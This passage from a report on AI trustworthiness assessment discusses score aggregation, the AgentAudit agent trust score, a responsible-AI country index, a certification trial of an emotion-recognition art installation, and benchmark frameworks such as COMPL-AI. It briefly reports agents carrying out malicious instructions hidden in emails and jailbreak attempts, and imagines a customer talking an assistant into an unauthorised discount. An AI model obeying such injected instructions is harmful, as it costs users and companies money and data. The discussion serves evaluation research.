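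Such rules are called non-compensatory, but they can still favour a system with a dangerous weakness. P beats Q on five of the six dimensions, so with equal weights P wins the comparison easily. The rule ignores the size of each difference, so P's very low score for data protection counts as just one loss. Excluding systems with a dangerous weakness requires a minimum level, which a non-compensatory rule does not necessarily provide.

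Counting wins can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three systems finish in these orders:

| Dimension | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A | B | C |
| Fairness | C | A | B |
| Security | B | C | A |

A beats B on two dimensions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so every system loses to another. The OECD handbook connects such problems with the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can have all of a short list of reasonable properties. The handbook concludes that there may be no perfect rule for combining indicators either. An index's designer has to decide which of a rule's faults matter least for the index's purpose.

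### A trust score with a cap

Some recent scores combine an average with a partial veto. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or booking software. Ten modules each give a score from 0 to 100, and the Composite Trust Score is their weighted sum. Following the user's instructions and getting correct results from tools have the highest weights, at 0.15 each. Security has a weight of only 0.08, so an agent that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would reach 92.

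To prevent this, Nag and colleagues cap the total at 30 if an agent scores 29.9 or less for security, for reporting its tools' results faithfully, or for keeping to the expected course of a task. The agent that scored 0 for security then gets 30 instead of 92. But the cap means that a tiny difference in one score can change the total sharply. An agent with 30 for security and 100 for everything else gets 94.4, but with 29.9 for security it would get 30. The cap also doesn't apply to low scores on the two modules with the highest weights, so an agent could score 0 for tool correctness and still get 85 if its other nine scores were perfect.

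Averaging returns at the next level. Nag and colleagues tested five language models on nine tasks and published the mean of the nine totals:

| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5 | 80.6 |
| Sarvam 105B | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6 |

GPT-5 hit the cap on two tasks, one with malicious instructions hidden in an email and one with a direct attempt to break the model's safety rules. Its good results elsewhere lifted its mean to 80.6, which obscures the two critical failures. On the other seven tasks, GPT-5 averaged 95.0 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.6. Almost all of the 14.5-point difference between their overall means comes from two tasks, each run once per model, and its size depends heavily on where Nag and colleagues set the cap. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the results of every test, including its own.

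For models lower in the table, the total score doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Sarvam 105B carried out malicious instructions in four tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B more often avoided harm only because it failed to do the task. A company could partly guard against failed tasks by checking that the work gets done, but a model that carries out malicious instructions could lose it money or data. Nag and colleagues publish these classifications along with the scores. They describe their weights as defaults that they still have to calibrate with data.

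### How far a ranking can move

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) tests how much a trust score for skills, which extend what an AI agent can do, depends on its weights. It recalculates the scores of ten skills with 100 random sets of weights. On average, the standard deviation of a skill's score is 13 per cent of its mean, so a score of 0.70 would typically vary by about 0.09. This does not show how often two skills swap ranks, because their scores may rise and fall together.

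For P and Q, the exact answer is easy to find. Under the arithmetic mean, Q always gets 0.7, whatever the weights. If $w$ is the weight of P's weak dimension, P gets

$$0.9(1-w) + 0.1w = 0.9 - 0.8w$$

P is ahead as long as $w$ is below 0.25. If every possible set of six weights is equally likely, the chance that $w$ exceeds 0.25 is

$$(1-0.25)^5 \approx 0.24$$

Q therefore wins with about a quarter of all weightings. Under the geometric mean, P is ahead only if $w$ is below about 0.11, and Q wins with about 54 per cent of weightings. Reporting these shares would be more informative than reporting "P scores 0.77", because buyers would learn that the order depends on how much they value data protection. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) makes a similar argument. It criticises a safety leaderboard for ranking language models by a plain average, which ignores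 users' preferences, and proposes sampling preferences instead.

A more thorough test comes from an index of countries. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, rank 135 countries by how well they govern AI. The score combines government policy ($A$), the involvement of civil society ($C$) and general conditions such as the rule of law ($E$), and then applies a penalty $k$:

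$$\text{score} = k \times (0.6A + 0.1C + 0.3E)$$

The penalty multiplies a country's score by a factor that depends on how many AI systems with unacceptable risks the government itself uses. The factor is 0.96 for one such system and 0.9 for four or more. Adeleke and colleagues want to prevent good results elsewhere from fully offsetting such misuse, but the penalty is mild. A country with 80 points before the penalty and ten such systems would still get 72, ranking above a country with 70 points and none.

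An independent audit recalculated the ranking with 47 combinations of scaling methods, weights and aggregation rules. Among the methods that keep the index's linear form, about 65 per cent of countries moved by ten places or fewer, so more than a third moved further. The published ranges come from 15 combinations of five scaling methods and three sets of weights, after removing each country's highest and lowest rank:

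| Country | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |

Norway stays first under all these methods. South Africa's rank of 77th is much less informative, because other defensible choices would put it in the top 50. The ranges reflect different scaling methods as well as different weights, so the weights account for only part of the movement.

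In the audit, the geometric mean was the most disruptive choice, especially with equal weights, because many countries have zeros or very uneven results. Adeleke and colleagues leave it out of the published ranges because their index uses arithmetic means. This is reasonable, since a young field has many zeros and a geometric mean would penalize countries for starting late. But a reader who doubts that good policies can make up for the absence of civil society would want to see the wider ranges.

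The audit used a softened version of the geometric mean. To handle the zeros, the auditors added 50 to each score before taking the mean and subtracted 50 afterwards. If the scores of P and Q are multiplied by 100 and treated the same way with equal weights, P gets 71.6 and Q gets 70. P comes first again, so this seemingly technical adjustment reverses the result. When an index is reported to have passed a test with a geometric mean, readers should check how the testers handled low scores.

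### The dispute over a single number

The OECD handbook distinguishes aggregators from non-aggregators. Aggregators think that a total can capture something real and that people pay attention to it. Non-aggregators would publish only the separate indicators, mainly because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

People who favour combining the dimensions into one judgement can point out that buyers and regulators have to reach a decision anyway. A company comparing profiles of ten hiring products will weigh the dimensions somehow, perhaps by looking only at the one its manager cares about. A published formula at least lets others see and criticise the weights. A regulator who has to permit or forbid a system cannot give a separate answer for each dimension, and applicants who want to challenge a decision need to know what it was.

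Non-aggregators object mainly that a total hides which value was traded away and who bears the loss. System P scores high on everything except data protection. A company that buys it benefits from its accuracy, while applicants bear most of the risk that their CVs will leak. A total of 0.77 offsets the loss against the gain as if one person had accepted one in return for the other. The total also doesn't show what to repair, since a mediocre total could result from one bad fault or six small ones.

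A yes-or-no verdict can leave out as much information as a numerical score. Two applications may both count as trustworthy under the Fraunhofer rule, one because all its risks are negligible and the other because its developer gave up some fairness for accuracy and justified the choice well. The catalogue requires a detailed explanation in the second case, but a customer who sees only the verdict will not know about the trade-off.

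The two camps disagree less if the total is used only to choose among systems that meet every minimum, which is where the mean was useful for the drone classifiers. With a minimum of 0.5 in each dimension, P is excluded until its supplier improves data protection, and a weighted average can rank the remaining products. The company should state its weights and keep all six scores available, so that a works council that thinks data protection deserves more than a sixth of the weight can recalculate the ranking and see whether the company would have bought a different product.

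## Whether meeting the criteria shows that the risk is controlled

Any ranking of hiring products depends on the scores behind it. If software with a 0.9 for reliability often fails in practice, the works council may still choose a bad product, however often it recalculates the total. A published trial of the Fraunhofer catalogue lets readers check how much a good result proves, because the three researchers who ran it also reported the unfavourable numbers. They assessed a system and could not certify it, then rebuilt it and concluded that it met the criteria they had examined.

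### An art installation that reads faces

RIOT is an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer that takes the viewer through a riot. A webcam photographs the viewer's face, software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues. The software is based on EmoPy, an open-source program that nobody was developing any more.

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* describes the first attempt, in 2025. The researchers rated the protection requirement in all six dimensions and then examined two of them:

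| Dimension | Protection requirement | Examined |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Medium | Yes |
| Reliability | Medium | Yes |
| Autonomy and control | Medium | No |
| Data protection | Medium | No |
| Transparency | Low | Not required |
| Safety and security | Low | Not required |

The assessors judged that EmoPy's reliability could be certified if somebody improved the testing and documentation, but that its fairness could not, because its developers had never defined which groups to compare or how. The assessors therefore did not calculate any fairness metric, according to *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025), a workshop paper on the same assessment. Because there were no developers to fix the faults, the assessment could only end in a pass or a fail.

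For the second attempt, published in January 2026, Autischer and colleagues became the developers themselves. They rebuilt the old model as a baseline and then replaced it with a larger one. They also added more varied pictures, and labels for gender, race and age:

| Result | Rebuilt baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Mean confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women and for men | Not reported | 69.78% and 66.22% |
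| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not reported | 7.85 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not reported | 45.61% |
| Accuracy on blurred pictures | Not reported | 54.89% |

The minimum for accuracy was 60 per cent. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved system satisfied the catalogue's requirements for fairness and reliability.

They found the catalogue thorough but slow to use. Some questions almost repeat others, and the catalogue gives little guidance on answering its questions. They thought an audit guide by several European audit institutions could save time because it groups all its questions about data together, but that it would demand more expertise from its users.

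The catalogue also relies on documents and does not require the assessor to examine the code. This helps suppliers who want to keep their code secret, but it makes the catalogue almost unusable for a project that consists only of code. Relying on documents can also leave faults undetected. In 2025, the researchers judged from documents that the system performed well enough. When they tested the rebuilt model, its mean confidence was 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent it would have if it rated all four emotions equally likely.

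They also measured entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln p_i$$

The baseline's entropy was 1.38, close to the maximum for four emotions, which is $\ln 4$, or about 1.386. It gave the four emotions nearly equal probabilities, although its top choice was right more than half the time.

### What the conclusion depends on

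An assessor who reasons from "the criteria are met" to "the risk is controlled" relies on six premises:

1. The assessor has identified all the significant risks.
2. The assessment covers every dimension that matters.
3. Each metric captures the quality it stands for.
4. Somebody set the limits independently of the results, at a level that suits the possible harm.
5. The test evidence resembles real use.
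6. The result will still hold later.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 53 per cent. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent, depending on how they are related.

### Risks and dimensions left out

The catalogue's starting list of groups was of some use in the trial, because it includes age and the researchers found their worst result when they compared age groups. They could have expected this, because Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) had tested two systems that recognise emotions in faces and found that the strongest bias was by age, with a sharp drop in performance for people older than 34.

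But the starting list also includes disability, and the trial reports no results for disabled people. Someone with partial facial paralysis may hardly change expression when frightened, and the film might respond as if that person were calm throughout. A list can remind an assessor to consider a group, but testing for that group also requires pictures of its members.

Nobody can prove that a list of risks is complete, but two assessors who work separately can estimate how much they have missed. If the first finds $n_1$ faults, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the total is roughly

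$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one assessor finds eight faults, another finds six, and four of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 (8 × 6 ÷ 4). Together they have found ten different faults, so about two remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, but both assessors tend to miss the difficult ones, so the real number is probably higher.

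The trial's largest omission is two whole dimensions (data protection, and autonomy and control), which Autischer and colleagues left out for lack of time, although they had rated both medium. The catalogue's verdict rule covers all four dimensions rated medium, so even good results for the other two can't support a positive verdict, and the researchers don't claim one.

The missing dimensions matter for this application. The webcam photographs people's faces at public events, so an assessor would want to know who stores the pictures and for how long. The film also responds to viewers' emotions to influence what they experience next, so an assessor would want to know whether viewers can stop it or opt out.

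The low rating for transparency is also open to challenge. The researchers reasoned that a lack of transparency would not much affect the installation's safety or usefulness, but viewers who do not know that the film analyses their faces cannot object to it. The researchers also note that such a system might fall under the AI Act's special transparency obligations if it were brought to market.

### Does the metric capture the quality?

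Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem, since nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call such a quality a construct. **Construct validity** is the extent to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea into the debate about fair algorithms. They distinguish seven aspects of it, and each suggests a question about the installation:

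| Aspect | What it concerns | Possible question for the installation |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the results look plausible | Do the detected emotions make sense to someone watching the viewers? |
| Content validity | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Do four emotions cover what viewers express? |
| Convergent validity | Agreement with established measures of the same construct | Do the results match those of a well-tested method? |
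| Discriminant validity | Whether the measure picks up other constructs | Does the result depend on the viewer's age? |
| Predictive validity | Whether the measure predicts related facts | Do viewers with correct readings find the film more responsive? |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether the results support interesting hypotheses | Does the system detect more fear in frightening scenes? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure | Do some groups see a more hostile film? |

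Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is a matter of degree. In one of their examples, some American healthcare providers chose patients for extra care using models that predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care and so had cost less than equally ill white patients. Only 18 per cent of the patients one such model selected were Black. The model might well have met a criterion for predicting costs accurately, even though the risk of discrimination was not under control.

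A measure can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or it can depend on something else. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes these two main problems from the psychologist Samuel Messick, and both may affect the trial.

Confidence is the clearest case. Autischer and colleagues treat the rise from 27 to 78.7 per cent as an improvement in reliability. But a developer can raise a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. A classifier usually turns its four raw scores $z_1$ to $z_4$ into a confidence with the formula

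$$\text{confidence} = \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}}$$

Raw scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a confidence of 27 per cent. Multiplying all four by 24 raises it to 79 per cent but does not change which emotion the model chooses for any picture.

The change of training method may have had a similar effect. Both models were trained to favour the right answer, but only the improved model's outputs were trained as probabilities. Some of the gain in confidence may therefore come from the new training method and not from better recognition, although the trial did not test the two effects separately.

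The improved model also seems overconfident, though this is an inference from the published figures and not a finding of the trial. If its mean confidence of 78.7 per cent covers all test pictures, it is higher than the model's accuracy on them, which is about 68 per cent. The mean confidence is almost the same as the model's accuracy on the pictures it was trained on, 78.75 per cent, which is consistent with overconfidence. If the mean covers only correct answers, it cannot be compared with accuracy in this way. The baseline was right far more often than its confidence implied. A better criterion would limit the difference between confidence and accuracy, because a criterion that only requires higher confidence rewards overconfidence.

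The fairness metric compares accuracy between groups, so it misses differences in the kinds of mistakes the system makes. Suppose the system correctly recognises 68 of 100 calm faces in each of two groups. It mistakes the other 32 for surprised faces in the first group and for angry faces in the second. The accuracy gap is zero, but the film treats many calm people in the second group as if they were angry.

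"Accuracy" here means that the system's answer matches the label on a photograph, which may not match what the person felt. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that widely used labels may never have been properly validated. They recommend defining a concept explicitly before building a test for it. People can then discuss whether the definition is right separately from whether the test fits it, and those affected can help debate the definition without any technical knowledge.

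For the installation, such a definition would specify whether "anger" means an angry person or only an angry-looking face. Palmer might reasonably accept the second meaning for a film, but an employer using the software to judge staff could not. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a standard format for these definitions and a worksheet for checking them.

Such checks are uncommon. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading because they lack it. Catalogues already require a written reason for each metric, so an assessor could ask that the reason include evidence of validity, such as a comparison with viewers' own accounts.

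### Where the limits came from

Autischer and colleagues do not explain why the minimum accuracy is 60 per cent. The baseline falls below it and the improved model exceeds it, which may be a coincidence. But the 2025 paper describes the original system's performance as good enough, and the researchers treat the baseline as equivalent to the original. If the two are equivalent, accuracy that was acceptable in 2025 would have failed in 2026.

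A limit based on harm would start from what happens to the viewer. If the film branches three times and the readings are independent, a system with 60 per cent accuracy gets all three right for about one viewer in five. At 68 per cent, it does so for about one in three. The artist has to judge whether either figure is good enough, and it might be, since a viewer may enjoy the film even if the system misreads her.

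The fairness limits are even less clear. The researchers call the 7.85-point gap between racial groups acceptable without stating a maximum. The system would fail with a limit of five points and pass with a limit of ten.

The researchers also applied the 60 per cent minimum only to the overall result. Two of the published results are below it, those for people aged 70 and over and for blurred pictures. The researchers accept both because, they say, older people are not the installation's main audience, no more training pictures of them could be found, and whoever runs the installation can prevent blur. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers gave them after seeing the results. A stronger approach would have been to state in the AI profile, before testing, that the system was not suitable for older viewers, and then to ask how the installation would handle one who turned up anyway.

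The group of older people may have been as small as 57 faces, since 26 correct answers out of 57 gives 45.61 per cent. Even then, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so the true accuracy would probably be below 60 per cent. A less open developer could have hidden the problem by merging age groups. If those 57 people were part of a group of 1,000 aged 40 and over, and the system was correct for 68 per cent of the others, the combined figure would be 66.7 per cent.

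### Photographs and viewers

The researchers tested the improved model on three collections of photographs, not on people watching the film. They simulated headscarves, caps and strands of hair by covering parts of the photographs. Accuracy stayed above 66 per cent in these tests, which is encouraging, but the dark rectangles used to simulate headscarves only crudely resemble real ones.

The choice of four emotions causes a bigger problem. One of the collections sorts faces into seven classes, including happiness and sadness, but the researchers used only the four that the installation is assumed to recognise. The system will still give a viewer who finds the film funny one of those four labels, which will be wrong. If a fifth of the viewers' expressions fell outside the four classes, and the system did as well as before on the rest, its accuracy would fall to about 55 per cent, which is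 below its minimum, even though the model had not changed.

The assessment also left out parts of the installation. In 2025 the researchers defined the application as the part that receives centred pictures of faces and returns an emotion. This definition excluded failures to find a face in a dark room and the rules that decide how the film responds. The researchers also had to assume which version of EmoPy the installation used, because its creators had not disclosed it.

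The group labels are also estimates, because the pictures came without information about race, gender or age and the researchers used a program called FairFace to add it. Mistakes in these labels tend to make gaps look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the program puts one face in ten in the wrong group, regardless of how easy its emotion is to read, the measured gap is 80 per cent of the true one. A measured gap of 7.85 points would then correspond to a true gap of about 9.8.

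A small test with real viewers could answer many of these questions. If the researchers asked 200 viewers after one scene what they had felt, they could estimate how often the system's output matched the viewers' answers, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The viewers' answers would be imperfect too, since people can misremember or misreport their feelings, but they would come from the situation in which the system is used.

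### How long the result lasts

Wallach and colleagues point out that a measure valid in one context may not be valid in another, so its validity has to be checked again whenever the context changes. A touring installation might need a new check at every venue, because a brighter room, a different camera or an older audience could change the results.

The usual way to deal with this is to give seals and certificates an expiry date. *Trustworthy AI* sets out the rules for a seal of quality from Know Center, the Austrian research centre where two of the trial's three authors work. The seal is valid for 24 months. The centre assesses a system during research or at the prototype stage. After that, the applicant monitors the system, keeps the records for five years and confirms to the centre that the monitoring is taking place.

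A customer who sees the seal in its second year therefore relies partly on an assessment of a prototype and partly on the supplier's assurances. The rules list criteria such as traceable outputs and protection of personal data, but they set no numerical limits, and Know Center has discretion over whether to award the seal. It can withdraw the seal if it finds out that the supplier no longer meets the standards.

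The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* recommends regular repeat audits as well as monitoring throughout a system's life. For the emotion recognition, the easiest safeguard would be to rerun the published tests after every change to the model and repeat a small test with viewers at each new venue.

### Would another assessor agree?

A measure also needs to be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives a similar result. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. For an assessment catalogue, the equivalent test is whether two competent assessors who examine the same system reach the same conclusion.

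Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, provide some evidence from a related task. They used a language model to write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Three people with legal training then rated how likely each system was to comply with one article of the AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

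$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The raters' agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This means they disagreed roughly a third as much as they would have by chance. Marino and colleagues consider this agreement too low for strong conclusions.

Much of the disagreement came from two of the six raters, one unusually strict and the other unusually lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The raters disagreed most about Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, which are close to the two dimensions in the emotion recognition trial. One description of a credit-scoring system received ratings of 1, 5 and 5, so its supplier's prospects would have depended on who rated it.

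Giving assessors more definite evidence might reduce such disagreement. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, warn that assessors may interpret the same evidence differently when a method relies on narrative checklists or on their own scoring. In their framework, assessors score security controls from 0 to 3 by inspecting items such as configuration files and logs instead of written statements about security. Software then calculates the results by fixed rules, so the same scores always produce the same result, although assessors could still disagree about a score. The Fraunhofer catalogue leaves more room for interpretation because it relies on documents and reasoned judgement.

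*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reports better agreement, but its volunteers had a task that was probably easier than judging whether a remaining risk is acceptable. They scored how well published reports covered the social effects of AI models. In 390 cases that were scored twice, the two scores were identical 85 per cent of the time, and alpha was 0.75 for one set of reports and 0.83 for the other.

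None of these studies compared the verdicts of two teams that had each worked through a whole catalogue. Disagreement could be greater in a full assessment, because the teams would also choose the risks, metrics and limits. For example, one team might have compared three age groups and the other five, and only the second might have noticed the problem with older viewers.

Language models could make verdicts more consistent. In Marino and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the experts' median for 113 of the 120 extracts. But consistent verdicts are not enough to show that the risk is controlled. Everyone who runs the trial's published test should get an accuracy of about 68 per cent, and they would all miss the amused viewers.

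### When the developer is the assessor

In the second trial, the same three people built the system, chose what to examine, collected the evidence and judged the result. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that an independent assessment would have provided more validation. They left out two dimensions, accepted the results for older people and blurred pictures, and called the racial gap acceptable. Each decision has an explanation, but all of them made a positive conclusion easier to reach.

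The researchers had no product to sell and published the unfavourable figures along with the code. A company preparing to launch a product would have more reason to make the same choices and less reason to disclose them. This is why *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on audits of leading AI companies, recommends that auditors define metrics and criteria themselves instead of only checking the company's choices. It also recommends disclosing financial ties, preventing companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between the industry and auditing.

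Independent testers have found serious faults in finished products. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that infer gender from a face. IBM's program was wrong for about 35 per cent of dark-skinned women but only 1 per cent of light-skinned men. The paper also gives an example that supports internal assessment. Twitter's own team and outside researchers both confirmed that the company's software for cropping pictures favoured white faces.

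Developers know their system best and can test it every week, so it would be wasteful to exclude them. An outsider could make the decisions where a conflict of interest does the most harm. For the installation, the outsider would choose the dimensions, set the limits before the tests and supply some test pictures that the developers have never seen.

An independent assessor is of limited use if the role is undefined. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, finds that over half of the documents it covers do not specify an explicit role for the auditor, and that more than 66 per cent of the audits they describe are concepts or proposals. Readers of an assessment can at least ask for the details listed in *Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for reporting audits, including what the assessment left out, what the auditors could see and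 whether the company had paid them before. Readers can work out most of these details from the papers on the emotion recognition trial, but not from the short statement that the system "satisfies the certification requirements".

### The case for the trial

Defenders of the catalogue can reply that the trial did what an assessment is supposed to do. It showed that the researchers had been unable to check for discrimination because they had no information about gender, race and age. It also led them to test confidence, robustness and separate groups, where the old documentation had mainly reported accuracy. They then fixed much of what they found, and produced the documentation as they worked instead of as an extra task at the end. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, a later paper from the same research centre, draws on this experience to recommend a cycle in which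 each fault becomes a development task and the assessor then applies the same criteria again.

This is a strong argument for using the catalogue during development. Its users can benefit from finding some risks even if the list is incomplete. The researchers claimed no more than this, since they were studying the certification process and say that their result does not amount to compliance with the AI Act.

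Some of the 14-point rise in accuracy may come from easier test pictures. The researchers measured the baseline on two collections of pictures and the improved model on a test set that also drew on a third. The baseline's accuracy varied widely with the pictures, from 60.80 per cent on one collection to 51.29 per cent on the other. Running the baseline on the new test set would show how much of the rise comes from the change of pictures.

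It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the catalogue. The researchers gave the model over 300,000 adjustable parameters, trained it by a more common method and added more pictures. A competent team might have done all this without the catalogue. To find out, somebody would have to give two teams the same weak system, let only one use the catalogue, and have outsiders test both results. The catalogue would probably make the most difference to the checks on separate groups, which a team interested only in accuracy could easily leave out.

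The evidence from the trial may be enough for a film in a gallery, because a wrong reading there does little harm. A hospital that wanted to use the same model to notice when patients are afraid would need a new assessment. Many of its patients would be over 70, and the researchers say the model's weakness with older people would need fixing before it could be certified for other settings.

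## Applications built on general-purpose models

A **general-purpose model**, also called a foundation model, can be used for many tasks, unlike the emotion model, which the film and the hospital would both use for the same task. Its developer trains it on huge amounts of text, pictures or other data, and other companies then use it to answer customers, summarise contracts or write software.

The top-down phase derives criteria from a known use, so an assessor who has only the model can't rate the damage a failure could do or decide how many errors to tolerate. A finished application has a known use, but the company under assessment often only rents the model, so it can't inspect the training data and may not find out when the developer changes the model.

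### Testing the model and testing the application

In the Fraunhofer IAIS white paper *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) transfer the institute's catalogue to applications built on general-purpose models. They argue that nobody can show that a general-purpose model is trustworthy in general, because that would take evidence for an unlimited number of tasks. The possible damage also depends on the use. For example, software that recognises people in camera pictures could switch on a porch light or help run a driverless train.

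Mock and colleagues compare this to programming. A team that lets a model write some of its code has no reason to drop its tests, because the tests check what the program does, whoever wrote it. The comparison is limited because programmers can read the generated code, while a company that rents a model can usually see only its answers.

In the white paper's procedure, the developer defines the application's task and permitted inputs, analyses the risks and sets metrics, chooses a model, selects data, builds and tests the application, and monitors it in use. Evidence about models matters most when the developer is choosing one. The developer can compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method, and rule out models that often produce false or offensive text.

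After that, the application needs its own tests. A model that summarises news articles well may be poor at summarising calls for tenders, where a reader needs specialist knowledge to see what is important. The developer can also introduce faults. If a company trains the model further on its own data, bias in that data can make the application discriminate.

Mock and colleagues keep the catalogue's six dimensions and add risks to each. The cases in the last column are invented, for an assistant that answers an internet provider's customers:

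| Dimension | Some of the added risks | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Stereotypes from unfiltered training data | Customers with foreign names get less helpful answers |
| Autonomy and control | Blind trust in confident language | A customer cancels a contract without checking the terms |
| Transparency | Invented justifications | The assistant cites a clause that does not exist |
| Reliability | False statements, outdated knowledge | The assistant quotes last year's prices |
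| Safety and security | Inputs that manipulate the model | A customer talks the assistant into an unauthorised discount |
| Data protection | Disclosure of sensitive material | An answer contains another customer's address |

Unlike the catalogue, the white paper proposes handling conflicts between dimensions with a weighted sum of the metrics. The weights depend on the application's risks and protection requirements. This sum can help a developer choose between two models, but it should not replace the catalogue's veto on unacceptable risks.

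### From a false answer to a test

Suppose the internet provider wants the assistant to answer questions about contracts and connection faults. The assistant uses **grounding**, meaning the software searches the provider's documents and adds the relevant passages to the customer's question before the model answers.

The developer starts by defining which inputs the assistant should handle. Mock and colleagues give the example of a cake recipe, which makes no sense as an input for an application that troubleshoots internet connections. But questions about notice periods are clearly part of this assistant's job, and a wrong answer could cost a customer a year's fees.

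False answers are especially likely when the documents don't contain the right one. In the white paper's example, a recruiter asks software about an applicant's certificates, and the model must not invent any if the application mentions none. The provider's assistant similarly must not invent a right to cancel. The breakdown might look like this:

| Step | Possible entry for the assistant |
|---|---|
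| Risk | A customer acts on a false statement about a contract |
| Objective | Customers can rely on statements about contracts, and reach a person when the documents have no answer |
| First criterion | Less than 1% of the answers about contracts contain a false statement |
| Second criterion | At least 95% of the questions that the documents do not answer go to a member of staff |
| Third criterion | The assistant answers at least 80% of the questions that the documents do answer |

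The third criterion is there because an assistant that passed every question to staff would meet the other two and be useless.

To test the first criterion, the provider's staff collect questions and check the answers against the contracts. If the true share of false answers is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent answers is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, this chance falls below 5 per cent at 299 answers, so the provider needs that many without a false statement to support its claim with the usual 95 per cent confidence. If it plans to allow one false answer, it needs 473 answers.

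Mock and colleagues warn that a model's output can change with the wording of the input, so the staff should ask each question in several ways. But five wordings of one question, like neighbouring frames of a video, are not five independent tests.

Checking hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so many developers would use a second language model. If that model misses one false answer in five, finding none in 299 answers supports an upper limit of 1.25 per cent on the rate of false answers, rather than 1 per cent. Mock and colleagues note that a second model can influence the result and that critical cases still require people.

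When an answer is false, the developer needs to find out why. The model may have invented something, or the search may have found an old price list that the model repeated accurately. A better model would not fix the second problem, and no benchmark of the model alone would reveal it.

### COMPL-AI starts from the law

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) starts from the AI Act instead of a specific use. The framework comes from the university ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. It translates six ethical principles from the Act into 18 technical requirements for language models and assigns benchmarks to the measurable ones.

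One branch starts from the principle of transparency. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and this obligation becomes the requirement "disclosure of AI presence". The benchmark for this requirement has 74 invented scenarios with yes-or-no questions, some of them misleading. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model denies being human.

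Every benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1, and Guldimann and colleagues take a simple average at each level, on the grounds that the Act does not rank its requirements. But, as in VDE SPEC 90012, the grouping still affects the averages. In the 2024 results, Yi-34B scored higher than Mixtral when they averaged the principles (0.75 to 0.74) but lower when they averaged the requirements (0.68 to 0.69). Both models are now long out of date, but the same reversal could happen with newer ones.

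COMPL-AI tests the model in isolation. The principle of human agency and oversight therefore has no requirement at all, since it concerns how people use the whole system. Several other requirements turned out to be difficult or impossible to measure:

| Requirement | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Explainability | No suitable benchmark |
| Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) | No clear technical definition and no benchmark |
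| Suitability of the training data | No access to the data |
| Interpretability | Benchmarks only for whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy |
| Protection of personal data | All models scored 1, because the test could not detect memorised data |
| Copyright | Almost perfect scores, from a test that covers only certain popular books |
| Traceability | All models scored 0, because none came with a watermark for its text |

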